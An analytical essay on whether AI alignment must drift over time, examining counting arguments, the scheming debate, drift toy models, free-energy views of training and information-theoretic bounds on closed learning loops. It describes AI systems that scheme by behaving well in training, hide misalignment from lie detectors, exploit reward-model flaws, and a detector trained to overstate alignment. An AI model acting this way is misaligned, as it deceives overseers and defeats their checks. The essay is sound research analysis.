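*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) builds a "Second Law of Value" on KL divergence. An agent bets according to its beliefs p, while the world follows the true probabilities q. Its gain is D(q||r), the most it could win against a baseline r, minus D(q||p), the amount it wastes through error. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the baseline assumes 50%, the agent can gain at most 0.02 nats a toss. An agent that is 95% sure of heads wastes 0.56 and steadily loses its stake, whereas one that accepted the baseline would break even. The waste shrinks as the agent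 learns, which is the opposite direction to Fadli's law. But q describes the world rather than what people want, so a chatbot could predict patients perfectly and use the knowledge to flatter them.

Even with the right reference, one has to choose a direction for the divergence. D(π*||P) averages over the reference's outputs, so it heavily penalises a system for leaving some of them out. D(P||π*) averages over the system's outputs, so it penalises those that the reference would almost never give. Suppose the reference is an ideal chatbot that gives two good replies, A and B, 49.95% of the time each, and a harmful reply, C, 0.1% of the time to keep the divergences finite. A repetitive chatbot gives A 99.8% of the time and B and C 0.1% each. A careless one gives A and B 40% each and C 20%.

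| Chatbot | Entropy | D(π*\|\|P) | D(P\|\|π*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Repetitive | 0.02 | 2.76 | 0.68 |
| Careless | 1.05 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Wang and colleagues' measure puts the chatbot that does harm one time in five much closer to the ideal than the one that repeats itself harmlessly. Measuring in the other direction reverses this ranking, and seems the better choice if harm is the main concern.

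However, D(π*||P) is easier to compare across models. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) shows that the average of −log P over examples drawn from the reference equals the reference's entropy plus D(π*||P). The reference's entropy is the same for every model, so given enough examples of what people want, engineers can tell which of two models has the lower divergence without knowing π*. Calculating D(P||π*) requires the probability that the reference would give to the model's outputs, which is harder to get from examples.

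Wang and colleagues also prove an identity that splits D(π*||P) into three parts: one for the wrong total probability of safe outputs, one for the wrong mixture among safe outputs, and one for the wrong mixture among unsafe outputs. For the careless chatbot, all of the 0.22 comes from doing harm too often. For the repetitive one, all of the 2.76 comes from lost variety among safe replies. Reporting the three parts separately would be more informative than adding them up.

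A small divergence per word can also add up to a large one over a long text. If each word contributes 0.01 nats, a thousand words contribute 10. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) shows that a model can be close to the true distribution by this kind of per-word measure while the entropy of its long outputs is far off.

### Whose reference, and how much variety

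KL divergence does not determine which reference to use. Suppose a panel of doctors wants a chatbot to answer 90% of questions about doses and refuse the rest, while a panel of lawyers wants it to answer only 10%. A chatbot that does exactly what the doctors want has a divergence of zero from their standard and 1.76 nats from the lawyers'. Averaging the two standards gives a chatbot that answers half the questions, which neither panel asked for and which is 0.37 nats from each. The chatbot's alignment could improve by one panel's standard while declining by the other's.

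It is also unclear when a loss of variety reduces safety. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports an argument that perfect alignment is impossible and that a range of competing AI systems, which can correct one another, may serve people better. This argument supports variety between systems, and chatbots could differ from one another even if each one were repetitive.

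Within a single system, the answer depends on what the chatbot has lost. If replies A and B give the same advice in different words, the repetitive chatbot has lost nothing that matters to a patient. If A recommends penicillin and B is for patients allergic to it, the loss could kill someone, yet D(π*||P) is 2.76 nats in both cases.

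## Whether drift follows from aligned systems being rare

A different argument for drift goes back to Boltzmann's counting. A gas leaves one half of its box because very few of the possible arrangements have every molecule there. If very few of the possible configurations of an AI system are aligned, perhaps repeated changes will carry the system away from alignment in the same way. The argument has two premises:

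1. Aligned configurations are a tiny share of all configurations.
2. Modifications to the system act like random motion among configurations.

One argument is that because few of a model's possible configurations are aligned, an aligned system will become misaligned after enough modifications. A configuration here is a setting of the model's parameters, together with anything it has stored in memory. Fadli's claim that noise always raises "ethical entropy" relies on much the same reasoning.

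### The warm pot

In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined a version of this argument that they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for apparent alignment, as long as their tests for alignment are fixed and unreliable. Clymer and his co-authors imagine agents whose long-term memories gradually change their values. Developers use lie detectors to find and retrain agents that have drifted. Retrained agents eventually drift again, and nothing corrects the ones that the detectors miss, so undetected misalignment builds up.

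One analogy for drift is a warm pot in a cold room. The fast molecules are in the pot and the slow ones are outside it. Random collisions break up this special arrangement, and the pot cools. Clymer and colleagues, who use this analogy, suggest that an aligned system is in a similarly special configuration. A burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out, and perhaps the developers' power to select for alignment runs out too.

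They call this last resemblance "probably just a cute coincidence" and offer a better reason from reinforcement learning. A language model trained for long enough against a fixed reward model, which scores its answers, learns to exploit flaws in the scoring, for example by using high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family". They expect drift to find the flaws in alignment tests in the same way. But reinforcement learning finds flaws because exploiting them raises the score, whereas random changes are not guided by a score. How soon random changes reach a flaw depends on how common hidden misalignment is among the nearby configurations, which they have not yet shown.

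A reader commenting on Clymer and colleagues' post adds that if training for success at tasks gives a model bad goals, the reward is the cause and "drift" is the wrong word. The reader also points out that random damage to a model's fine-tuning would probably move it back towards the base model its developers started from. A base model may behave badly in incoherent ways, but it is hardly a random draw from all possible configurations.

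### Hidden misalignment is rare too

Clymer and colleagues themselves find the argument "suspiciously general". Developers correct the misalignment they notice, so a system can stay misaligned only if it hides it well, which is also a very special configuration. If special configurations tend not to last, hidden misalignment shouldn't last either.

Suppose a system has a million possible configurations, of which 100 are aligned, 900 have hidden misalignment and the rest are visibly bad. Each modification moves the system to a random configuration, and developers undo the change if the result is visibly bad. In the long run the system spends equal time in each of the 1,000 configurations that developers accept, so it is aligned 10% of the time. If 900 configurations were aligned and 100 had hidden misalignment, it would be aligned 90% of the time, even though fewer than one in a thousand configurations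 would be aligned. The share of time the system is aligned therefore depends on how common alignment is compared with hidden misalignment, not on how rare it is among all configurations.

If many such systems all start out aligned, the aligned share must fall at first even in the second case, because it cannot exceed 100%. But it levels off at 90%, and individual systems regain alignment as well as lose it.

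The argument therefore needs some asymmetry between alignment and hidden misalignment. Clymer and colleagues suggest that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, since a system with almost any goal could have a reason to look aligned. Their claim is about the regions of parameter space where models do about equally well in training, and they say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested it.

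### Choosing what to count

Configurations that vary continuously can't be counted, and different ways of measuring a region of them give different answers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The question has no answer until we specify how to draw the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

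Liouville's theorem justifies using volume to measure probability for a gas, because the gas's motion preserves volume in phase space. Gradient descent does not preserve volume in parameter space. Suppose each step brings every parameter 10% closer to its best value. With 1,000 parameters, one step shrinks a region of starting points to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ of its volume. Training gathers many starting points into a few end points, so a region's share of the volume is not the probability that training ends there.

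In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist argument that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences, and nearly all of them are useless, but evolution does not find proteins by drawing sequences at random. The comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who treats training as a random draw. It works less well where nothing selects for the property in question. Humans, for example, carry a broken copy of a gene that lets most mammals make vitamin C, probably because our ancestors got enough vitamin C from fruit that selection did not preserve the gene.

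A reader commenting on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that friendly goals would be rare on almost any measure that doesn't have very specific information built into it. The post's author accepts that counting gives some evidence, but thinks it should count for less the further the measure is from how developers actually train systems. That seems right, and it means the argument depends on facts about training.

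### The dispute over scheming

The best-known dispute about counting concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out an argument that a system needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward without scheming, whereas a schemer could earn it with almost any long-term goal. On this argument, there are "more" schemers, so we should expect training to produce one.

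Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this argument in 2024 on the AI Optimists blog, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They say the same reasoning would prove that neural networks only memorise. Their example is a network learning to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. A function picked at random from these would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but real networks do learn to solve new problems.

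Networks can also represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained "poisoned" networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't give outcomes equal probability just because we know of no reason to favour any of them. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

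Their example doesn't justify a figure that low. It shows that counting functions is a mistake, but several people replied that one should count parameter settings instead, because simple functions correspond to many more of them. Suppose a model stores 100 bits. A function that uses 20 bits leaves the other 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings implement it, while a function that uses 60 bits has only 2⁴⁰. One 20-bit function therefore has as many settings as about a trillion different 60-bit functions combined. Counting settings favours simple functions, which often generalise well.

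This count's implications for scheming are less clear. In a comment under Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that it favours schemers, because "pick a goal at random" is a short specification and a capable system with any goal could do well in training by scheming. Another reader asks what counting adds once goals are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, its chance of heads is probably close to 60%, even though nearly all the possible values are far from that.

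Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version, in which scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He defends it with an analogy. Bob lives in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that Bob ate out, we should guess that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he once played golf, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, should not change that guess much. Likewise, learning that training avoids memorisation need not tell us much about whether it avoids scheming.

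This is a reasonable defence of what to believe in ignorance, but Carlsmith accepts that direct evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh the count. There is a little such evidence about unintended goals. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay mentions an agent that ignored a coin and went to where the coin usually was. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, although countless odd goals would also have fitted the new episodes. Nobody can yet predict such results in general. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists a simplified version of the coin problem as unsolved even for networks two units wide. The agent was also far too simple to scheme, so the result is only weak evidence about Byrnes's argument.

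### Volume against loss

Statistical mechanics offers a way to combine the size of a region with whatever attracts a system to it. Suppose a learner moves downhill on its loss L while random noise of strength T pushes it about. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the long-run probability of finding the learner in a region is proportional to

V × e^(−L/T),

where V is the region's volume and the loss is roughly constant inside it. This is the Boltzmann distribution again, applied to whole regions. The most probable region is the one with the lowest free energy, F = L − T log V.

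Suppose a misaligned region is e²⁰ (about 485 million) times larger than the aligned one. If its loss is higher by ΔL, the odds that the system is in the misaligned region rather than the aligned one are e^(20 − ΔL/T) to 1.

| Extra loss of the misaligned region | Long-run odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 485 million to 1 for misaligned |
| 15T | 148 to 1 for misaligned |
| 20T | Even |
| 25T | 148 to 1 for aligned |
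| 40T | 485 million to 1 for aligned |

The counting argument uses only V. It gives the right answer if the two regions have the same loss, as they might if no test could distinguish hidden misalignment from alignment. It also works if the noise is so strong that loss hardly matters. Otherwise, a loss difference of more than 20T, or 0.2 if T is 0.01, is enough to outweigh the much larger volume.

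But a real model could have a far larger volume ratio. If each of a billion parameters could vary over a 1% wider range in the misaligned region than in the aligned one, the misaligned region would be about e^(10,000,000) times larger, and the loss difference would have to exceed 10 million T to outweigh this. Finding out which effect is stronger requires measuring the volume ratio, the loss difference and the noise in training.

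*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, 2025) investigated the noise in small image-recognition networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Networks too small to fit all the training images settled as if at a positive temperature, which rose with the learning rate. Larger networks, which could fit every image, behaved similarly at moderate learning rates, but at low rates their temperature fell towards zero and they kept moving towards a minimum of the loss. As the temperature falls towards zero, even a slight difference in loss would eventually outweigh any fixed difference in volume.

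These results support the free-energy picture less than they may seem to. Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose each temperature to make the formula fit, then checked that the temperatures were well defined and rose with the learning rate. They also had to use a rough estimate of the entropy of the weights. The formula may describe where such networks settle without predicting which of two distant regions a network will reach.

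### When more data changes the winner

In Bayesian learning, each parameter setting gains or loses probability according to how well it predicts the data. If we measure loss per example, T is 1/n after n examples, so more data has the same effect as cooling. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use this to compare a simple misaligned solution with a complex aligned one that fits the data better. The logarithm of the odds for the misaligned solution is roughly

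Δλ log n − n Δℓ,

where Δℓ is its extra loss per example and Δλ is its advantage in simplicity. The number λ measures how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as we demand a closer fit. Simple solutions have a smaller λ and keep more room around them.

Suppose Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.01. After 1,000 examples, volume favours the misaligned solution by 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, to 1, and its extra loss reduces those odds by a factor of only e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The two effects balance at about 9,100 examples. After 20,000, the aligned solution is favoured by about 10⁴⁴ to 1.

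Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present this as a danger, because training might stop before the learner has moved from the simple, misaligned solution to the aligned one. But in their model more data moves the learner towards alignment, the opposite of what the drift hypothesis predicts. This happens only if the aligned solution has the lower loss on that data. If the two losses are equal, the misaligned solution's advantage keeps growing as data is added.

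The theory is exact for Bayesian learning, but Levine describes it as a central open question whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way. Some evidence suggests that it can. In one experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, small networks resembling language models first approached a simple solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that had memorised the training data and fitted it better. A preference for simplicity can evidently help or harm, depending on which solution is simpler.

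### Measuring the regions

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) tried to measure such volumes. They moved a trained network's parameters in many random directions and recorded how far they could go before its outputs changed by more than a set amount. From these distances they estimated the probability that random initial parameters would already behave like the trained network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

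Training still routinely produces models like Pythia. Training can reliably reach a configuration even if it is extremely rare, so we can conclude very little from the first premise of the counting argument unless the second is also true.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal image classifier with a poisoned one, whose training pushed it to get certain data wrong. The poisoned network had the smaller volume by the end of training, as they had predicted, which fits the idea that networks that generalise well take up more of parameter space. But for much of training, until about 30,000 steps, it had the larger volume. Around the same time, its loss on ordinary test data diverged sharply from its loss on the data it was pushed to get wrong. The volume estimates are much more likely to be too low than too high, and Scherlis and Belrose do not know how large the error is.

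Nobody has yet measured the volumes of aligned models and of models with hidden misalignment, which the drift hypothesis depends on. Scherlis and Belrose hope that their method might eventually help detect scheming. If schemers resembled poisoned networks, the asymmetry would favour alignment. But a model that pursues a consistent hidden goal may be quite unlike one trained to fail on new data.

The second premise, that modifications act like random motion, also has difficulties. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed models' parameters at random and found that performance stayed nearly the same within a certain region, or basin, and collapsed outside it. Larger models tolerated larger changes, and safety training formed a basin of its own.

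A long enough random walk would still leave the basin. If each step has length 0.01 and the basin has radius 1, the walk leaves after about 10,000 steps, since its distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. But it would then probably reach a model that no longer works, which developers would notice, rather than one with hidden misalignment, which has to remain capable.

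Deliberate changes are more dangerous than random ones. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning, which is designed to undo a model's training, moves the model in nearly the worst possible direction and degrades it quickly. Because the attacker chooses the direction, this result is not evidence that random changes would also degrade the model quickly.

### Two toy models

Clymer and colleagues built two simple models of drift. The first has 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each is randomly assigned a probability of drifting and a probability of being detected if it drifts. At each step, some agents become misaligned, and selection removes those that the developers detect.

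The aligned share fell only with the logarithm of the number of selection steps. If it dropped by five percentage points between steps 10 and 100, it would drop by another five between steps 100 and 1,000. The decline slowed because selection removed the agents that drifted fastest. When the starting population had fewer agents with a drift probability near zero, more misalignment built up and became undetectable before the rate of drift levelled off.

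The second model uses gradient descent to train four parameters, including the system's alignment and the bias of the detector that measures it. Training rewards capability and a good reading on the detector, and occasionally penalises alignment. The detector increasingly exaggerated alignment, and actual alignment then fell to zero. A system that was 80% aligned could get a reading of 90%, for example, so its alignment could fall without increasing the loss.

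In a real system, a change that makes a detector less accurate might also damage abilities the system needs. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for making the detector less accurate, alignment no longer fell to zero, and if the penalty was large enough, the system stayed aligned.

Both models assume a push towards misalignment, which is the agents' probability of drifting in the first and the occasional penalty in the second. They show how fast drift might happen and what might stop it if such a push exists. They can't establish the counting argument's claim that random modifications create one.

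### The authors' verdict

Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that its developers did not train to be harmless or honest, should have been much more likely to have coherent bad goals, but its written reasoning looks mostly benign. The misalignment they have seen in other models mostly resembles characters from the training text or behaviour that reinforcement learning rewarded, rather than goals that arose by accident. Their small fine-tuning test gave mixed results.

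They think the hypothesis may fit more capable systems better, since those systems would have more reason and ability to hide their goals. Even then, drift might be slow enough for developers to keep improving their tests before misalignment can go undetected. Overall, they guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be "either inaccurate, or unproblematic", but they still consider it a real possibility and want others to test it.

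## Whether a closed loop must lose information about human values

The counting argument needs modifications to behave like random motion. Wang and colleagues start instead from a theorem about information that holds for every closed loop, however it learns. They use it to argue for a "trilemma": no society of AI agents can combine continuous self-evolution (the agents keep improving themselves), complete isolation from outside correction, and safety invariance (the agents stay aligned throughout).

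### The data processing inequality

Suppose three random variables form a chain X → Y → Z, so that Z depends on X only through Y. The data processing inequality says that Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

To prove it, we can add up what Y and Z together reveal about X in two ways, starting with Y or starting with Z:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

Someone who already knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, because mutual information never is. Therefore I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z). The difference is I(X;Y|Z), which is how much more someone who knew only Z would learn about X from Y.

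For example, a friend who misreports a coin toss one time in ten gives 0.53 bits of information about it. If she tells a second friend, who also misreports what he hears one time in ten, his report is wrong 18% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. After a third such friend, the report carries 0.20 bits. But if the second friend always says the opposite of what he hears, his report still carries 0.53 bits, because anyone who knows his habit can reverse what he says.

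In a closed loop, the next state depends on what people want only through the present state. Wang and colleagues therefore write the whole process as a chain,

π* → Θ₀ → D₁ → Θ₁ → D₂ → Θ₂ → …,

where Dₜ is the data that the models generate for round t. The original developers put some information about π* into the starting parameters Θ₀, and everything afterwards comes from those parameters and chance. By the data processing inequality,

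I(π*;Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*;Θₜ).

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound more carefully, letting the new parameters depend on the old ones as well as on the new data, as in most real training.

For this argument, the first three of the four questions have good answers. The states are the models' parameters, the quantity is mutual information, and the assumption that makes it monotone is isolation, which engineers can arrange. The fourth question, whether the quantity tracks what we care about, is harder to answer.

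### Information can stay the same

Wang and colleagues write that information about safety constraints "decreases monotonically" and "inevitably degrades", but their lemma proves only that it can't increase. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that trains only to predict its predecessor's outputs. Its average loss is smallest when it gives each output the same probability as its predecessor did, so with perfect training its behaviour never degrades, however many rounds the loop runs.

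Real training isn't perfect, but a system can also keep what it knows by storing it. *MAGE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that share a growing memory, proves that the memory's information about the right answers never falls from one round to the next. The proof uses the same chain rule as the one above. It works because the new memory contains the old one plus an addition, and the addition can't reduce the information already there. The proof fails if the system deletes worked examples that are still informative. In a closed loop, the data processing inequality also stops the information from rising, so it would stay constant in a memory that keeps everything.

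A frozen copy of the original model would also preserve everything Θ₀ contained about what people want, just as a frozen constitution preserves its text. Wang and colleagues suggest periodically comparing the agents with the original model and resetting them if they have strayed. They present this as a way out of the trilemma, but the loop is still closed if the copy and the reset rule are part of the system.

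Another remedy they propose is to make agents forget some of what they know, by weakening their parameters or deleting their oldest memories. If the agents choose what to forget by an internal rule, forgetting can't add information about π* and will often remove some. It might still improve their behaviour, which suggests that information and safety are different things.

### When the standard is fixed

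Mutual information is defined between random variables. As Finzi and colleagues point out, an object that isn't random contains no information in Shannon's theory. Wang and colleagues define π* as one particular distribution, so if that definition is taken literally, I(π*;Θₜ) is zero in every round, however well or badly the model is aligned, and the lemma's inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

We can repair this by assigning probabilities to the different things people might have wanted. I(π*;Θₜ) then measures how well an outsider who starts with those probabilities could infer the right one from the model's parameters. But this means the measure can change with the probabilities while the model and its behaviour stay the same. If a model contains the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, it has 1 bit of information when the outsider considers yes and no equally likely, and 0.47 bits when the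 outsider is already 90% sure of yes.

Another repair uses algorithmic information theory, which applies to individual strings of symbols and needs no probabilities. The information that a string x contains about a string y is roughly how much shorter the shortest program that prints y becomes if it can read x. Epstein (2013), in *Randomness Conservation over Algorithms*, describes Leonid Levin's result that a deterministic function cannot increase this information by more than a constant that depends on the function. Epstein extends such bounds to procedures that keep revising their output and settle only in the limit, with an exception for what the paper calls "exotic" strings.

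Here x could be the starting parameters and y a written statement of what people want. The constant is roughly the length of the function's program, since that program might contain y. If the code for a training loop is a megabyte long and the statement is a tenth of that, the bound rules out nothing by itself. One would also have to show that the code contains little information about the statement. Even a tight bound would not distinguish good behaviour from bad, because flipping every bit of a string barely changes its algorithmic information.

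### One bit and three kinds of behaviour

Suppose a model can do either A or B, and people regard only one of them as safe. Each is equally likely to be the safe one, so the safety standard contains one bit of information. The developers gave the model the right answer, and it has stored that answer correctly. However, it doesn't use the stored answer and chooses by flipping a coin, so it acts safely half the time.

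Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a closed loop may filter its own outputs before training. Suppose this model keeps only the acts that match the stored answer. Its successor then trains only on safe acts and always acts safely. If the model instead keeps only the acts that do not match, its successor never acts safely. Neither rule requires new information about what people want, so the loop is closed in both cases.

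| Model | Information about the safe act | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 1 bit | 50% |
| Follows the stored answer | 1 bit | 100% |
| Defies the stored answer | 1 bit | 0% |

The defiant model still has one bit of information because it always gives the opposite of the right answer, so anyone who knows this can reverse its output to get the right one. The information is therefore at its maximum whether alignment is perfect or entirely absent.

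This is also a counterexample to the trilemma as a general claim, because the system is isolated, keeps evolving and remains safe. Once the model follows the stored answer, it generates only safe acts, so its successors learn only safe acts and stay at 100%. Meanwhile, other parts of the model can keep improving, for instance at a game whose rules it already contains.

Something similar can happen in realistic training. The later paper by Wang and colleagues studies loops in which one model writes questions, another answers each of them several times, and training treats the most frequent answer as correct. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions, and the answering model is right 60% of the time on 80 of them and 40% of the time on the other 20. Its average accuracy is 56%. If training makes it always give its most frequent answer, its accuracy rises to 80%. If it had favoured the wrong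 answer on 80 questions and the right one on 20, again 60% of the time, the same training would have lowered its accuracy from 44% to 20%. If nobody can tell in advance on which questions it favours the wrong answer, its parameters contain about 0.28 bits about each correct answer, both before and after training, in both examples.

That later paper concedes that the bound does not describe how a loop uses its information, so it proposes a "learnable information gain". A small model is trained on one round's data, and the gain is how much harder the next round's data are for it to predict than the data it was trained on. If the small model fits its training data exactly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. The gain may help detect when a loop has stopped producing anything new, but as a measure of safety it has the same weakness. When the coin-flipping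 model starts to follow its stored answer, the divergence is 1 bit and the entropy falls by 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The gain is also zero when the model starts to do the opposite of the stored answer.

### What the inequality does limit

A model can't reliably do what people want if it has too little information about what that is. Let e be the share of acts that are unsafe, averaged over the two possible standards, and let h(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. Once we have seen the model's act, finding out whether it was a mistake tells us which act is safe, and the other way round. Seeing the act therefore leaves us with at most h(e) of uncertainty about the standard. But the act comes from the parameters, so by the data processing inequality it can't reveal more than they do, and they leave 1 − I bits of uncertainty. It follows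 that

h(e) ≥ 1 − I.

This is a simple case of Fano's inequality. If half a bit is left, h(e) must be at least 0.5, so the model makes mistakes at least 11% of the time. Because h(e) = h(1 − e), it also makes mistakes at most 89% of the time.

| Information left | Possible share of safe acts |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0–100% |
| 0.9 bits | 1.3–98.7% |
| 0.5 bits | 11–89% |
| 0.1 bits | 32–68% |
| None | 50% |

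A system that loses information about what people want can't behave as well, but it also can't behave as badly, because acting consistently against people's wishes requires information about what they are. A model that followed its stored answer would get worse if it lost the answer, but one that defied it would improve from 0% to 50%.

These figures are averages over what people might have wanted. If A is in fact the safe act, a model that always does A is right every time, even if it would also have done A had people wanted B. So a system can lose all its information about the standard and remain perfectly aligned with the standard people actually hold. It would then be safe by luck, and could not respond correctly to the facts about people that it had lost.

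The bound is more useful as a limit on improvement. In the earlier example of ten independent yes-or-no questions about what people want, the model started with 4 of the 10 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 6 bits, or an average of 0.6 per question, and h(e) ≥ 0.6 means an average error of at least 14.6%. No closed loop can get below that floor, however long it runs or however well it trains. (A model that knows four answers and guesses the other six is wrong 30% of the time.) The written rules that raised the limit to 7 bits would lower the floor to about 5%. The bound therefore counts against the hope that a model will discover, by talking to itself, preferences that nothing in its training reflects. It gives no reason to expect that a model which already has the information will start to behave worse.

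### Rare outputs and missing samples

Wang and colleagues use a separate theorem about sampling, which doesn't depend on the information inequality, to get from isolation to a decline in safety. If a model generates N outputs for a round of training, and a certain kind of output has probability P(A), the chance that none of them is of that kind is (1 − P(A))ᴺ. With 10,000 outputs, the chance of missing a kind is 0.005% if the model produces it once in 1,000 outputs, 37% if once in 10,000, and 90% if once in 100,000.

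They then assume that if neither A nor anything in its "neighbourhood" appears in the data, the next model's probability of A will on average be at most

(1 − η)P(A) + r,

where η is a positive constant. So the model gradually forgets what it never practises. The theorem considers a set A of safe outputs that an aligned system would produce with probability at least δ, but whose whole neighbourhood the model now produces with a probability of only about 1/N. It concludes that A faces "systematic decay pressure" and that the divergence D(π*||P) grows.

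Some good behaviour could plausibly disappear this way. A chatbot that rarely encounters a certain kind of emergency might lose the right response to it after several training rounds without examples. But the theorem doesn't show that a closed loop must lose its alignment.

For one thing, the theorem applies only after much of the damage has been done. If an aligned system would give a certain safe reply 1% of the time and the model does too, the chance that 10,000 outputs include none of them is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Something else has to make the reply a hundred times rarer first. The paper's corollary includes the condition "if recursive training enters" such a stage and says that isolated systems "typically" degrade, but the abstract presents this as an impossibility.

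The assumption about decay also covers only the rounds that miss A. Suppose P(A) is 1 in 10,000 and the next model copies the frequencies in a sample of 10,000. The chance that the sample contains no A is 37%, exactly one A 37%, and more than one 26%. The average number is exactly one, so the average probability of A doesn't change. The average divergence can still grow, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability, so a loss raises it more than an equal gain lowers it. Even in the rounds that miss A, P(A) can rise under the bound if r is larger than ηP(A), and the paper doesn't specify how large r is.

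Choosing the neighbourhood is also hard. Language models generalise, so a model that practises refusing one dangerous request may well keep refusing another. If the neighbourhood of a rare refusal includes all refusals, and those make up 5% of outputs, a sample of 10,000 outputs will almost certainly contain some. If the neighbourhood includes only near-identical refusals, samples will often contain none, but then there is much less reason to assume that the rare refusal can't recover.

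Perhaps the most serious problem is that the sampling argument doesn't depend on A being safe, so it also applies to rare harmful outputs. In a well-aligned model these should be among the rarest outputs, so the argument predicts that the model will tend to stop producing them. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 times, 37% of rounds of 10,000 replies will contain no example of it, and by the same assumption its probability should then decay. Whether the loop as a whole becomes safer depends on which outputs it loses.

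Finally, the theorem allows probability either to move from safe outputs to unsafe ones or to stay within the safe set and concentrate on fewer outputs. Wang and colleagues count both as growing misalignment, since both can raise D(π*||P). But their summary of the theorem describes a loss of safety in which the total probability of safe outputs falls, and that doesn't happen to a chatbot that only becomes repetitive. Even when probability does move to unsafe outputs, their proof shows only that a lower bound on the divergence rises. The divergence itself could still fall, for example from 0.5 to 0.3 while the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

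*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, makes a more careful claim. An agent that chooses its own updates may keep ones that are unsafe in new situations if its way of choosing leaves out relevant constraints. The survey calls this a "possible mechanism" of drift and denies that usefulness and safety are necessarily opposed. A similarly limited claim seems about right for the sampling argument.

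### What computation can add

Even with a limit on its information, a closed loop can learn to behave better, because few systems make full use of the information they have. A hospital's chatbot might contain the rule that an adult should not take more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, and still approve one gram every four hours because it has not worked out that this adds up to 6 grams. If it trains on answers that it has worked out step by step, it can learn to give the safe answer at once. In Shannon's theory, this training adds no new information, as with the chess program that learns from the rules alone.

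Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity to measure this kind of gain. They consider all the programs that can predict some data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity. The average number of bits is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to a learner with limited time. A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network and take the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 3 bits per token (a word or part of a word) to 2 over a million tokens, the network has learned about half a million bits of structure.

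With a time limit, computation can increase both quantities. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. If it turns 200 bits into a million, the sequence's Shannon entropy is still 200 bits. But if the generator is good, no fast program without the seed can predict the sequence, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Its epiplexity is close to zero, because it has no pattern that a fast learner could use.

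In another test, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the results of three cellular automata, simple rules that repeatedly update a row of black and white cells. The models soon learned everything about rule 15, which produces a repetitive pattern, and made no progress on rule 30, whose results were effectively random for them. On rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, they kept improving with more training. All three rules are about equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much epiplexity. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* concludes from this that a model generating its own training data has to keep that data in a "Goldilocks Zone", neither too simple nor too hard for it.

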